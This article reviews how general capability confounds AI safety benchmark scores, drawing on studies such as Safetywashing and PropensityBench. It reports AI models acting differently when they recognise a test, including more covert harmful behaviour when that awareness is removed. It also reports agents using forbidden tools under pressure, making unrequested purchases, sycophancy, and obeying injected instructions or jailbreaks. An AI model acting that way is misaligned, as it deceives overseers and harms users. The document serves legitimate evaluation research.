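# General capability as a confound when safety benchmarks are used to judge AI developers

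## Why a safety score can reflect model strength instead of developer effort

A safety benchmark measures how safely an AI model behaves, using a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule. The items may be harmful requests, questions that invite a prejudiced answer, or small simulated tasks in which something can go badly wrong. Stanford University's HELM Safety is a typical example. It combines five tests, covers risks from fraud to harassment, and produces an average score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for safer behaviour (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). Most benchmarks measure safety crudely. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates.

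People use safety scores to compare the companies that build the models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has a panel of experts grade nine companies, partly on how their leading models score, and outlets such as Axios report the result as a ranking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard that ranks models by their average score on six tests of risky behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a programmer choosing a model to run as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with software tools, may compare the candidates on a single safety score. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) notes that auditors and policymakers increasingly treat such scores as evidence.

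Judging developers by safety benchmarks means inferring from a safer model that its developer was more careful. The *AI Safety Index* comes close to stating this inference outright. In it, the Future of Life Institute writes that strong performance on TrustLLM, a benchmark covering truthfulness, privacy and ethics among other things, "indicates that companies have invested in aligning their models". The inference is natural, since a company that works hard on safety should end up with a safer model, other things being equal. But other things are seldom equal, as the Institute recognizes when it recommends another set of tests in the same index because the traits they measure "do not automatically improve with model size or training compute".

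### Two causes behind one number

Models from different developers seldom have equal general capability, the common strength that shows up across tests of knowledge, reasoning and skill. Capability is a confound here because it affects the safety score and also differs between developers, so a reader can mistake its effect for the effect of the developers' efforts.

Developers with more money can buy more data and computing power, which make their models more capable. Greater capability affects the safety score, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The score also depends on safety effort, meaning what a developer deliberately does to make a model safer beyond making it more capable. Money pays for safety effort too, so a rich developer may have both more capable models and more safety effort.

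Suppose one developer's model scores ten points above another's on a safety benchmark. The gap could come from effort, capability, or both, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Knowing that stronger models generally score as safer doesn't help much. Capability might improve the answers, but we would see the same pattern if it had no effect and the rich companies that build stronger models also did more safety work. Correcting the scores by subtracting whatever capability predicts may therefore remove some of the effect of real effort.

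Model strength and developer effort are also hard to separate because the same training can improve both safety and capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, observe that a system better aligned with human preferences may avoid hazardous behaviour and may also be far more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants. Much of this happens in post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training on text. When a developer pays people to rate a model's answers, the ratings may help make the model both safer and more competent.

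### How strength moves a score

Capability reaches the score by several routes, and they do not all point the same way.

One reason is that many safety items are essentially reading or reasoning questions. R-Judge consists of 571 records of what AI agents did, and the model under test has to label each one safe or unsafe. To notice that an agent has leaked a password, a model must first follow what the agent was doing. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that accuracy on this task, averaged over the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (the scale, explained below, runs from −1 to +1). A developer could therefore rise a good way up that ranking without working on safety. However, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU, so the link between R-Judge results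 and general capability depends a good deal on which measure people report.

Incompetence can push the score the other way, because a failed attempt at harm often looks like good behaviour. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps, and its main score is the average share of the grading criteria that the agent met. Wang and colleagues turned this into a safety score by subtracting it from one. Whether the agent refused does not enter the calculation. An agent that declines and an agent that sets off willingly and botches the job can both come out looking safe. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues set side by side, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest result on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Perhaps it refused a lot, or perhaps it fumbled; the score would be the same. (Weakness is no guarantee of a good score, mind you. Mistral-Nemo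 did worse still on GPQA and came out among the less safe models.)

Stronger models also know more about dangerous subjects. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses expert-level laboratory problems, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 22.0% for human experts, 27.3% for Llama 4 Maverick and 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b, with error margins of seven or eight points for the models. If a benchmark counts such knowledge as a hazard, its safety score will fall as models improve, whatever their developers do. Yu and colleagues give an extreme example, in which GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 is not capable of it. That difference doesn't show that OpenAI was more careful when it developed GPT-2.

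Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they disagree about how fast it grows with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for it in the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that it grew with size as a power law. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, instead had 37 models sort conversations into tests and real use. Models of up to 2 billion parameters did little better than guessing. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, and training models to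 follow instructions made more difference than size did. The two results may be compatible, since a model's internal activity can differ between tests and real use without the model being able to use that difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Nayan and colleagues added a line saying that a grader would assess the response, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% across 35 models. But a line saying that the situation was real lowered it slightly further, to 12.2%, so the extra caution does not seem specific to tests. Comparing cases where a model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't would not resolve the question either, because an obvious hazard may prompt both suspicion and caution. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that in early versions, models that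 met a hazard straight away often suspected a test. Experiments that change a model's awareness provide better evidence, and *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing awareness increases covert harmful behaviour while adding it reduces such behaviour. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models said they were being tested but behaved much the same. Recognising a test does make some models behave more safely, but how much this adds to a typical safety score is unknown.

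### Being able and choosing

It helps to split the rate of harm into two factors:

rate of harm = chance of being able × chance of choosing harm when able

The second factor is the model's propensity, which *PropensityBench* (2025) treats as separate from capability. Here, "choosing" the harmful course means only that the model takes it when it could also have carried out the alternative, and implies nothing about the model's intentions.

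Suppose two hypothetical models, X and Y, each have 1,000 opportunities to do harm. X is able to carry out the harmful act in 300 cases and chooses to in 50% of them, so it does harm 150 times, a rate of 15%. Y is able to in 900 cases and chooses to in 25% of them, so it does harm 225 times, a rate of 22.5%. Ranking the models by rate of harm makes X look safer, even though Y chooses harm half as often when it is able to do it.

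X would also lose its advantage if its developer made it as capable as Y without changing its propensity. Its rate of harm would triple to 45%, twice that of Y. Y is the stronger model, so it would need a propensity of about 17%, a third of X's, to match X's original 15% rate of harm.

Real pairs like this exist. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from real phone use and gave them to eight agents that operate phones. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription first. The agent can stop and ask the user, which is safe, or buy the subscription, which is unsafe. It can also tap somewhere irrelevant, which harms nobody and is no evidence of good judgment. Tang and colleagues counted the three outcomes separately:

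| Agent | Took a relevant action | Unsafe, of all moments | Unsafe, of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM 9B | 28.5% | 9.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 10.4% | 14% |

AutoGLM has a marginally lower overall unsafe rate than the other agent, but when it takes a relevant action, that action is more than twice as likely to be unsafe. Across the eight agents, general skill with phones correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action and at only 0.239 with choosing safely among relevant actions. These are ordinary correlations on the raw percentages, and eight agents is a small sample. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots on a subset of 200 moments, the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the agents looked safer because they could no longer see the screen.

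The split is hard to carry out in practice. Each agent's conditional rate covers only the moments when that agent managed to act, so the 33% and the 14% come from different mixtures of situations. An agent can also fail to act for reasons other than inability. When Tang and colleagues changed the instructions about what an agent may do without asking, Gemini's share of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5% on the moments they re-ran, though the model was the same. In an ordinary benchmark, a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what it was asked.

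### Rank correlation

To see how closely safety scores follow capability, researchers usually compare orderings. They rank the models by capability, rank them again by safety, and ask how well the two lists agree. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, puts a number on the agreement. Here are five invented models, with rank 1 for the lowest score:

| Model | Capability | Rank | Safety | Rank | Difference in rank |
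|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 62 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 35 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 71 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 93 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 90 | 5 | 88 | 4 | 1 |

Square the differences and add them up, which gives 4. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

so here ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated ones tend to fall near 0. Only the order counts. If model E had a capability of 900 instead of 90, ρ would still be 0.8, which is convenient when the units of a benchmark mean little in themselves.

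Five models is a small sample, though. Of the 120 possible orderings, eight give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in fifteen.

Ren and colleagues use the term "capabilities correlation" for the correlation between models' capabilities scores and their safety scores. A capabilities score is a single number computed from several capability tests, and a higher safety score means a safer model. A positive correlation means that stronger models tend to score as safer, and a negative one means that they tend to score as less safe. The correlation can be near zero even when capability affects the safety score, because better comprehension may raise the score while greater hazardous knowledge lowers it, and the two effects can cancel.

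### The word "safetywashing"

People had a word for this worry, "safetywashing", before anyone had measured it. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong in July 2022, by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted money and attention, more people would present their projects as more helpful to it than they were. The word may be older, since one reader replied that it had been familiar in AI ethics circles in 2018. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) likewise wrote about companies that exaggerate their commitment to safety.

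Both posts were about what people say. Ren and colleagues defined "safetywashing" more narrowly, as presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their version can be checked against data, and they found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability.

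## The 2024 study of how safety benchmarks correlate with capability

Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, wanted to know which problems safety researchers should prioritize. Some flaws in AI models shrink by themselves as the models get stronger, while others persist or get worse. If truthfulness improves whenever a company trains a bigger model, safety researchers might do more good by working on something else. Ren and colleagues therefore measured how closely a wide range of safety scores followed general capability. They discussed developers mainly as people who might pass off a capability gain as a safety gain. Some of their results matter little for setting research priorities but a lot for comparing developers.

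### From twelve tests to one score

The calculation begins with a table with one row for each model and one column for each of twelve capability tests. The tests cover academic and medical knowledge, mathematics, logic, common sense and the ability to predict the last word of a passage. A one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on every test, so Ren and colleagues standardised each column by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A standardised score of 1 then means that a model scored one standard deviation above the panel's average on that test.

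Each model still has twelve numbers, and the method needs one. Ren and colleagues took a weighted sum:

capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + w₂ × (score on test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

The researchers chose the weights by principal component analysis, a standard technique for reducing many measurements to a few. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would inflate the scores. Within that limit, the technique finds the set of weights that spreads the models' scores out the most, called the first principal component. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine and logic, adding the test scores together spreads the models out most, and the sum works as a measure of general capability.

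The first component is the best weighted sum of the twelve test scores, and the share of variance it captures measures how well it summarises them. After standardising, each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total is 12 units. The first component would capture all 12 if the tests agreed perfectly, but only about one (8%), plus a little by chance, if they were unrelated. Ren and colleagues found that it captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had not had this post-training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports nearly 80% for base models, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half for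 another collection of scores.

A simple average of the test scores might have measured capability as well as the principal component did. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the results on the forum LessWrong, in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called shash42 asked why they had not used an average. Co-author Adam Khoja, who posts as adamk, replied that the component gives more weight to tests that discriminate better between models, but that averages would probably lead to very similar conclusions. Standardising gives every test the same spread, however, so the extra weight actually goes to tests that agree with the others. The published figures support Khoja's guess that averages would give similar results. Among chat models, the individual tests' correlations with the capabilities score ranged from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA, which suggests that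 the heaviest weight was only about one and a half times the lightest.

The tests have nearly equal weights, so a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. Meta's Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the smallest model in the panel, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, scored −7.56. These scores are meaningful only within the panel, since adding stronger models would lower the score of every model already in it.

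The last step is to calculate the capabilities correlation explained above. If a higher score on a safety measure meant a less safe model, Ren and colleagues reversed the measure, for example by counting the share of attacks that failed instead of the share that succeeded. They wrote the correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means ρ = 0.822.

Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. When this number wasn't published, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They could do this for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute has the advantage of not depending on anyone's choice of capability tests. It gave nearly the same ordering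 as the capabilities score, and the two correlated at 96.5% among base models. But compute can't separate capability from safety effort, since rich developers can afford both.

### Which safety scores rose with capability

The table gives the main results for chat models, grouped as Ren and colleagues described them. A "jailbreak" is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

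| Correlation | Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | With capability | With compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| | ETHICS | Judging everyday moral cases correctly | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| | ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from text chosen to fool models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| | TruthfulQA | Picking the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
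| | MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| | AdvGLUE | Understanding text despite typos and swapped words | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| | Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| | AdvGLUE++ | The same as AdvGLUE, with stronger alterations | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Low | Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
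| | CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| | GCG | Resisting jailbreaks made by an algorithm | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| | Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| | BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing by stereotype when the text gives no answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| | TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another AI model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
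| | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Strongly negative | Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| | WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests that clearly measure similar things. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability tests in the study correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models. (This figure is nearly equivalent to the 70.8% above, because if every pair of tests correlated at 67.5%, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variance, or 70%.) By this standard, a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 80% is about as close to a capability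 test as capability tests are to each other.

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low, which is a conventional cutoff. It happens to be close to the smallest correlation that 26 models can distinguish from zero. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation stronger than 39%, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Estimates near the cutoff are therefore very imprecise. Discrim-Eval's 33.2% is compatible, on the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 65%. Ren and colleagues gave no margins of error. Correlations from smaller panels can be even less reliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores among seven models, but it became +0.02 among eighteen.

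Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability. This matches the table, where nine of the eighteen are in the high group. Two of those nine, GPQA and QuALITY, are tests of knowledge and reading. They are included because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA tests graduate-level science, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. Without these two, seven of the remaining sixteen benchmarks are in the high group.

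Half is too low a figure for comparing developers, because it leaves out benchmarks on which stronger models score much worse. Ren and colleagues were studying safetywashing, for which such benchmarks are useless, so they described WMDP as not prone to the problem. But WMDP's correlation of −87.5% confounds a comparison as badly as one of +87.5% would, except that it makes the developer of the stronger model look less safe rather than safer. MACHIAVELLI and TAP have the same problem. Ren and colleagues classed their correlations as low, even though both are further from zero than 40%. If we ignore the sign and apply their own 40% cut-off, 13 of the 18 benchmarks are entangled with capability.

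The MT-Bench results are perhaps the most awkward for anyone who reads safety scores as evidence of effort. Researchers had used the benchmark to test alignment with human preferences, which developers do a lot of post-training to improve. Yet some of the best base models, which had not been through this training, scored higher than many of the chat models. A developer could evidently get a good alignment score by building a strong model without this post-training.

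### The same subject, scored differently

Ren and colleagues thought we usually can't tell from a benchmark's subject whether capability drives the score. For most areas of safety research, they set out the common arguments for and against the area being separate from capability, then showed that these arguments were a poor guide to the measured correlations.

How robustness, meaning a model's ability to behave properly when someone is trying to trip it up, correlates with capability depends on the test. In the older tests, an attacker alters the wording of ordinary reading tasks, and scores on these rose with capability. AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 65.5% and the unaltered tasks at 61.7%, so the attacks did not make the test more distinct from capability. Resistance to jailbreaks had a mild negative correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found the same division among image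 models, where accuracy on naturally confusing photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 97.9% and resistance to deliberately computed distortions at −41.8%.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about things that people commonly get wrong. In the multiple-choice version, the capabilities correlation was 81.2%. Ren and colleagues also had chat models write their own answers and used GPT-4o as a judge. When the judge considered only whether the answers were true, the correlation was 32.8%. But "I have no comment" is a perfectly truthful reply to any question, so there is a second score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, and this correlated with capability at 72.9%. It would be misleading to conclude from any one of these figures that truthfulness as such does or doesn't come with capability. (Measures of calibration, or how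 well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, split in a similar way: one tracked accuracy almost perfectly and another barely did.)

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of propensity measure something else. Scores rose with capability on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant in a situation. They fell on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which record what models tend to do. The researchers warned readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring the correlation in each case.

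The paper's appendix supports the warning. ETHICS has five parts, all of which test moral knowledge. The part on utilitarian judgments had a 75.0% correlation with capability among chat models, but the part on duties and excuses had only 38.8%, which is low by the paper's standard. HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up information, had a correlation of about 89% for dialogues and 18.4% for answers to questions. IFEval tests whether a model obeys simple instructions such as a word limit, which is surely a matter of propensity rather than knowledge, but its correlation was still 57.8%, since behaving well often takes skill. The distinction between knowledge and propensity therefore gives only a reasonable first guess about a new benchmark.

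### What Ren and colleagues recommended

Ren and colleagues make three recommendations. First, anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. Second, researchers should look for safety properties that can be measured apart from capability, and build benchmarks around those. Third, developers should not claim to have made a model safer unless they have made what Ren and colleagues call differential progress, meaning that safety has improved by more than the model's general improvement would explain. Developers also should not present results on capability-laden tests as evidence of safety.

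Their example of a developer doing this is Google DeepMind. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated half, the model only has to find the answer in the text. BBQ's creators included this second half as a foil for the first. It is largely a reading test, and its capabilities correlation was 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous half. Google DeepMind cited performance on the disambiguated half as a safety result when it released its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive. But readers could have taken what was largely a reading comprehension score as a sign of work on bias. BBQ remains popular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists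 accuracy on BBQ as the only bias result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ren and colleagues preferred benchmarks that exclude capability by design because they doubted that a warning label, or a rule that people should only compare safety methods on the same model, would be enough. Google DeepMind ignored the clear label on BBQ's second half. Early research on how well image models cope with blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers dropped them. When a score becomes popular and developers can raise it by making the model bigger, they have a strong incentive to do so.

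The first recommendation would be of limited help to people who compare developers. A published correlation of 80% is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but it doesn't show which developers are ranked too high, or by how much.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A property can be important even if it has a high capabilities correlation. Someone who uses a model for medical questions needs it to be truthful, whether the truthfulness came from a special effort or from more computing power. Ren and colleagues claim only that such problems will probably shrink as models improve and so need less attention from safety researchers. On LessWrong, adamk and colleagues called this a "Bitter Lesson" argument, after Rich Sutton's 2019 essay on how methods that make good use of growing computing power overtake the rest. Even this claim depends on the benchmark being good. As they acknowledged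 in a footnote, a score may track capability because the test omits exactly the cases where the property and capability would diverge.

A high correlation also does not show that safety effort makes no difference, because even large improvements leave a rank correlation unchanged if the order of the models stays the same. In the earlier example of five invented models, ρ was 0.8. Suppose the developer of model C works hard on safety and raises its score from 71 to 86. C is still third, behind E on 88 and D on 93, so ρ is still 0.8. It would also stay at 0.8 if all five developers raised their scores by five points.

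Capability also does not fully explain the order itself. In the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues wrote that capability largely explains the variance in many safety scores. Squaring a correlation of 82.2% gives 68%, the share of the variance in ranks that capability accounts for. Some of the remaining 32% is noise and some may be safety effort, but the study did not measure effort, so it cannot separate the two.

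Readers on LessWrong raised two further objections. One, from a user called nostalgebraist, was about the size of the effect. In a diagram of their method, Ren and colleagues had suggested that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope, meaning that the score goes up a lot for each unit of capability. nostalgebraist pointed out that these are overlapping quantities. In a straight-line fit,

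slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capabilities scores)

so once we know the correlation, the slope only adds information about how widely the scores are spread. It would be clearer, nostalgebraist suggested, to report that spread directly, or else to report only the slope. Khoja largely agreed. The authors had concentrated on correlations in order to have one standard measure for every benchmark, and they could have been more explicit about the rest.

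The size of the spread in scores matters when comparing developers. Two benchmarks could both correlate with capability at 90%, yet the strongest model in the panel might beat the weakest by 40 points on the first and by only 2 on the second. If two developers' models differ by 15 points, capability could easily explain the gap on the first benchmark but almost certainly not on the second, where safety effort becomes a serious candidate. Khoja made a similar point in reply, saying that a targeted safety method will tend to stand out where scores barely vary with capability. But a spread can also be small because most models score near the maximum. Most scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, so its 46.7% correlation reflects how models rank on tiny differences.

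The other objection, from shash42, is that the age of the models could confound the correlation, just as their developers' wealth could. Stronger models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety work. The correlation would then reflect how the industry happened to develop, and it could reverse. If developers of future models adopted unlearning, a kind of training that removes dangerous knowledge, stronger models might start to look safer on WMDP. Anyone who wanted a low correlation for a favourite benchmark could also get one by choosing the right models for the panel.

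Khoja accepted that the correlations are not causal, that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests, and that they may not hold for stronger models or new safety techniques. The authors had already noted in the forum post that TruthfulQA tracked scale less closely among weaker models than it did by 2024, and they expected the same change for sycophancy. Khoja defended the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. That seems fair for choosing what to research, where it may not matter much why truthfulness improves with each generation, so long as it does. The reason matters a great deal when judging developers, however, because correcting for capability can also remove the effect of real effort.

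The study found some evidence that post-training changes the relationship. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, the capabilities correlation was −65.5% among base models and −18.2% among chat models. Khoja said the differences between base and chat models were otherwise smaller and less consistent than the authors had expected.

### The models in the panel

Every model in the main analysis had open weights, meaning anyone could download and run it. Ren and colleagues left out closed models because some of the tests require the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, which are hard to get from a closed system, and because some of the testing software didn't support them. The analysis therefore included no Anthropic models and only two small Gemma models from Google. In an appendix, they added OpenAI's GPT-4o to a version of the capabilities score based on ten of the twelve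 tests, and it scored clearly higher than every open model. They did not report safety scores for it. The correlations therefore cover only models that were well behind the strongest available even in 2024.

The 26 chat models came from eight organisations, but eight of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 series and five were versions of Meta's Llama. Models in a series usually share much of their training data and methods, so the 26 models are not independent pieces of evidence, and the true uncertainty is wider than the margins calculated above. Desai and colleagues later accounted for this by resampling whole families of models instead of single models to estimate their margins of error. The Qwen models could also bias the result, because they made up four of the six weakest chat models. If Alibaba did something unusual in post-training, its effect on the safety scores could be mistaken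 for an effect of low capability.

Ren and colleagues did not compare the eight organisations, for instance by asking whether Meta's models were safer than their capability would predict. Khoja suggested on the forum that the method makes most sense within one class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. That would hold the developer roughly constant. The eight Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, would have been an obvious place to try this, but the paper gives no separate figures for them.

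The panel's wide range of models also makes the correlations look more relevant to leading developers than they are. Capability is bound to dominate when one model has hundreds of times as many parameters as another, but leading developers' models are much closer together. Epoch AI likewise cautions that its own correlations between capability tests depend heavily on the range of models included. Suppose a safety score correlates with capability at 0.82 in a wide panel. In a group whose capabilities are a quarter as spread out, with everything else unchanged, a standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.34. A benchmark could thus be near the top of Ren and colleagues' table and still rank the leading developers mostly by other things, which might include their safety work, the quirks of the test, or luck.

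## Correlation studies of newer models and agents

The models of 2025 and 2026 still differ mainly in general capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component captured 79.4% of the variance in the capability scores of frontier models (the strongest available), slightly more than Ren and colleagues found in 2024. If newer safety scores follow capability less closely, that is more likely because many of the newer tests measure something else, since general capability has not split into separate skills. Researchers increasingly give a model tools and a task, and record what it does.

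### Agents under pressure and under attack

*PropensityBench*, published in November 2025 by researchers at Scale AI, the University of Maryland and elsewhere, gives an agent a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and state the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, with a message that the fault is in the system, not the agent's actions. An agent that keeps to the rules then receives up to twelve messages that increase the pressure on it, for instance with a deadline or a financial loss. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. The forbidden tool needs no inputs, so even a weak model can operate it.

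The average score across 12 models was 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared safety, defined as 100 minus this score, with each model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was about 0.10. They concluded that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity. But with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

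The individual scores are more informative than the correlation. Google's three models all scored between 68.0% and 79.0%, and the newest and strongest of them did worst. OpenAI's four ranged from 10.5% to 46.1%, so even its worst model did much better than Google's best. Strength seemed to help within some product lines. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 33.2% and o3 10.5%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 66.5% with 8 billion parameters and 55.4% with 70 billion. These results are roughly what we would expect if developers' training choices mattered more than strength, although the study didn't measure those choices.

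Even so, careful training may not fully explain a low score. Much of o4-mini's apparent restraint was a reaction to alarming tool names. Its score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings in place.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers a different kind of safety, namely how well a system resists attacks. Its data come from a public competition the Institute sponsored in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers turned a selection of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models.

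The Institute plotted the average success rate of these attacks against GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, and found an R² of 0.097. R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.31, with stronger models slightly harder to attack. If the plot includes all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval is −0.17 to 0.67. Pairs of models from the same developer also fit the trend poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more robust.

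The Institute says that the strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into them. Its best example is two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a reliable way past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. Several companies had added new layers of protection in the meantime, such as separate models that monitor conversations. The Institute has worked with these companies on their defences, so its judgment deserves some weight, but its report includes no measure of effort to compare with the attack results, and the weak correlation with GPQA can't substitute for one.

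### Agreement between safety tests

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four agent safety benchmarks and found that the four rankings agreed no more than they would by chance. Two of the benchmarks test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, one tests whether it carries out harmful requests, and one tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.10. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the tests and the safest on another. If capability drove most safety scores upwards, the tests would have ranked the models in much the same order.

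Capability could be the main influence on each of the four tests even though the tests don't agree with one another. A W of 0.10 across four tests corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of tests. Capability alone could produce almost the same average if two of the tests correlated with it at 0.8, the other two correlated with it at −0.8, and the tests had nothing else in common. Two of the six pairs would then correlate at 0.64 and four at −0.64, which gives an average of −0.21.

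Desai and colleagues studied agreement on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure. Capability tests with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as tests with the same label. Safety tests often agreed weakly even when they shared a label. One reason may be that safety terms are loosely defined, so two tests of "bias" may measure different things. Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

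### Item response theory

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues looked for common traits behind models' safety benchmark scores. They analysed answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks using item response theory, a method developed for human tests. Two of the team were at the UK AI Security Institute.

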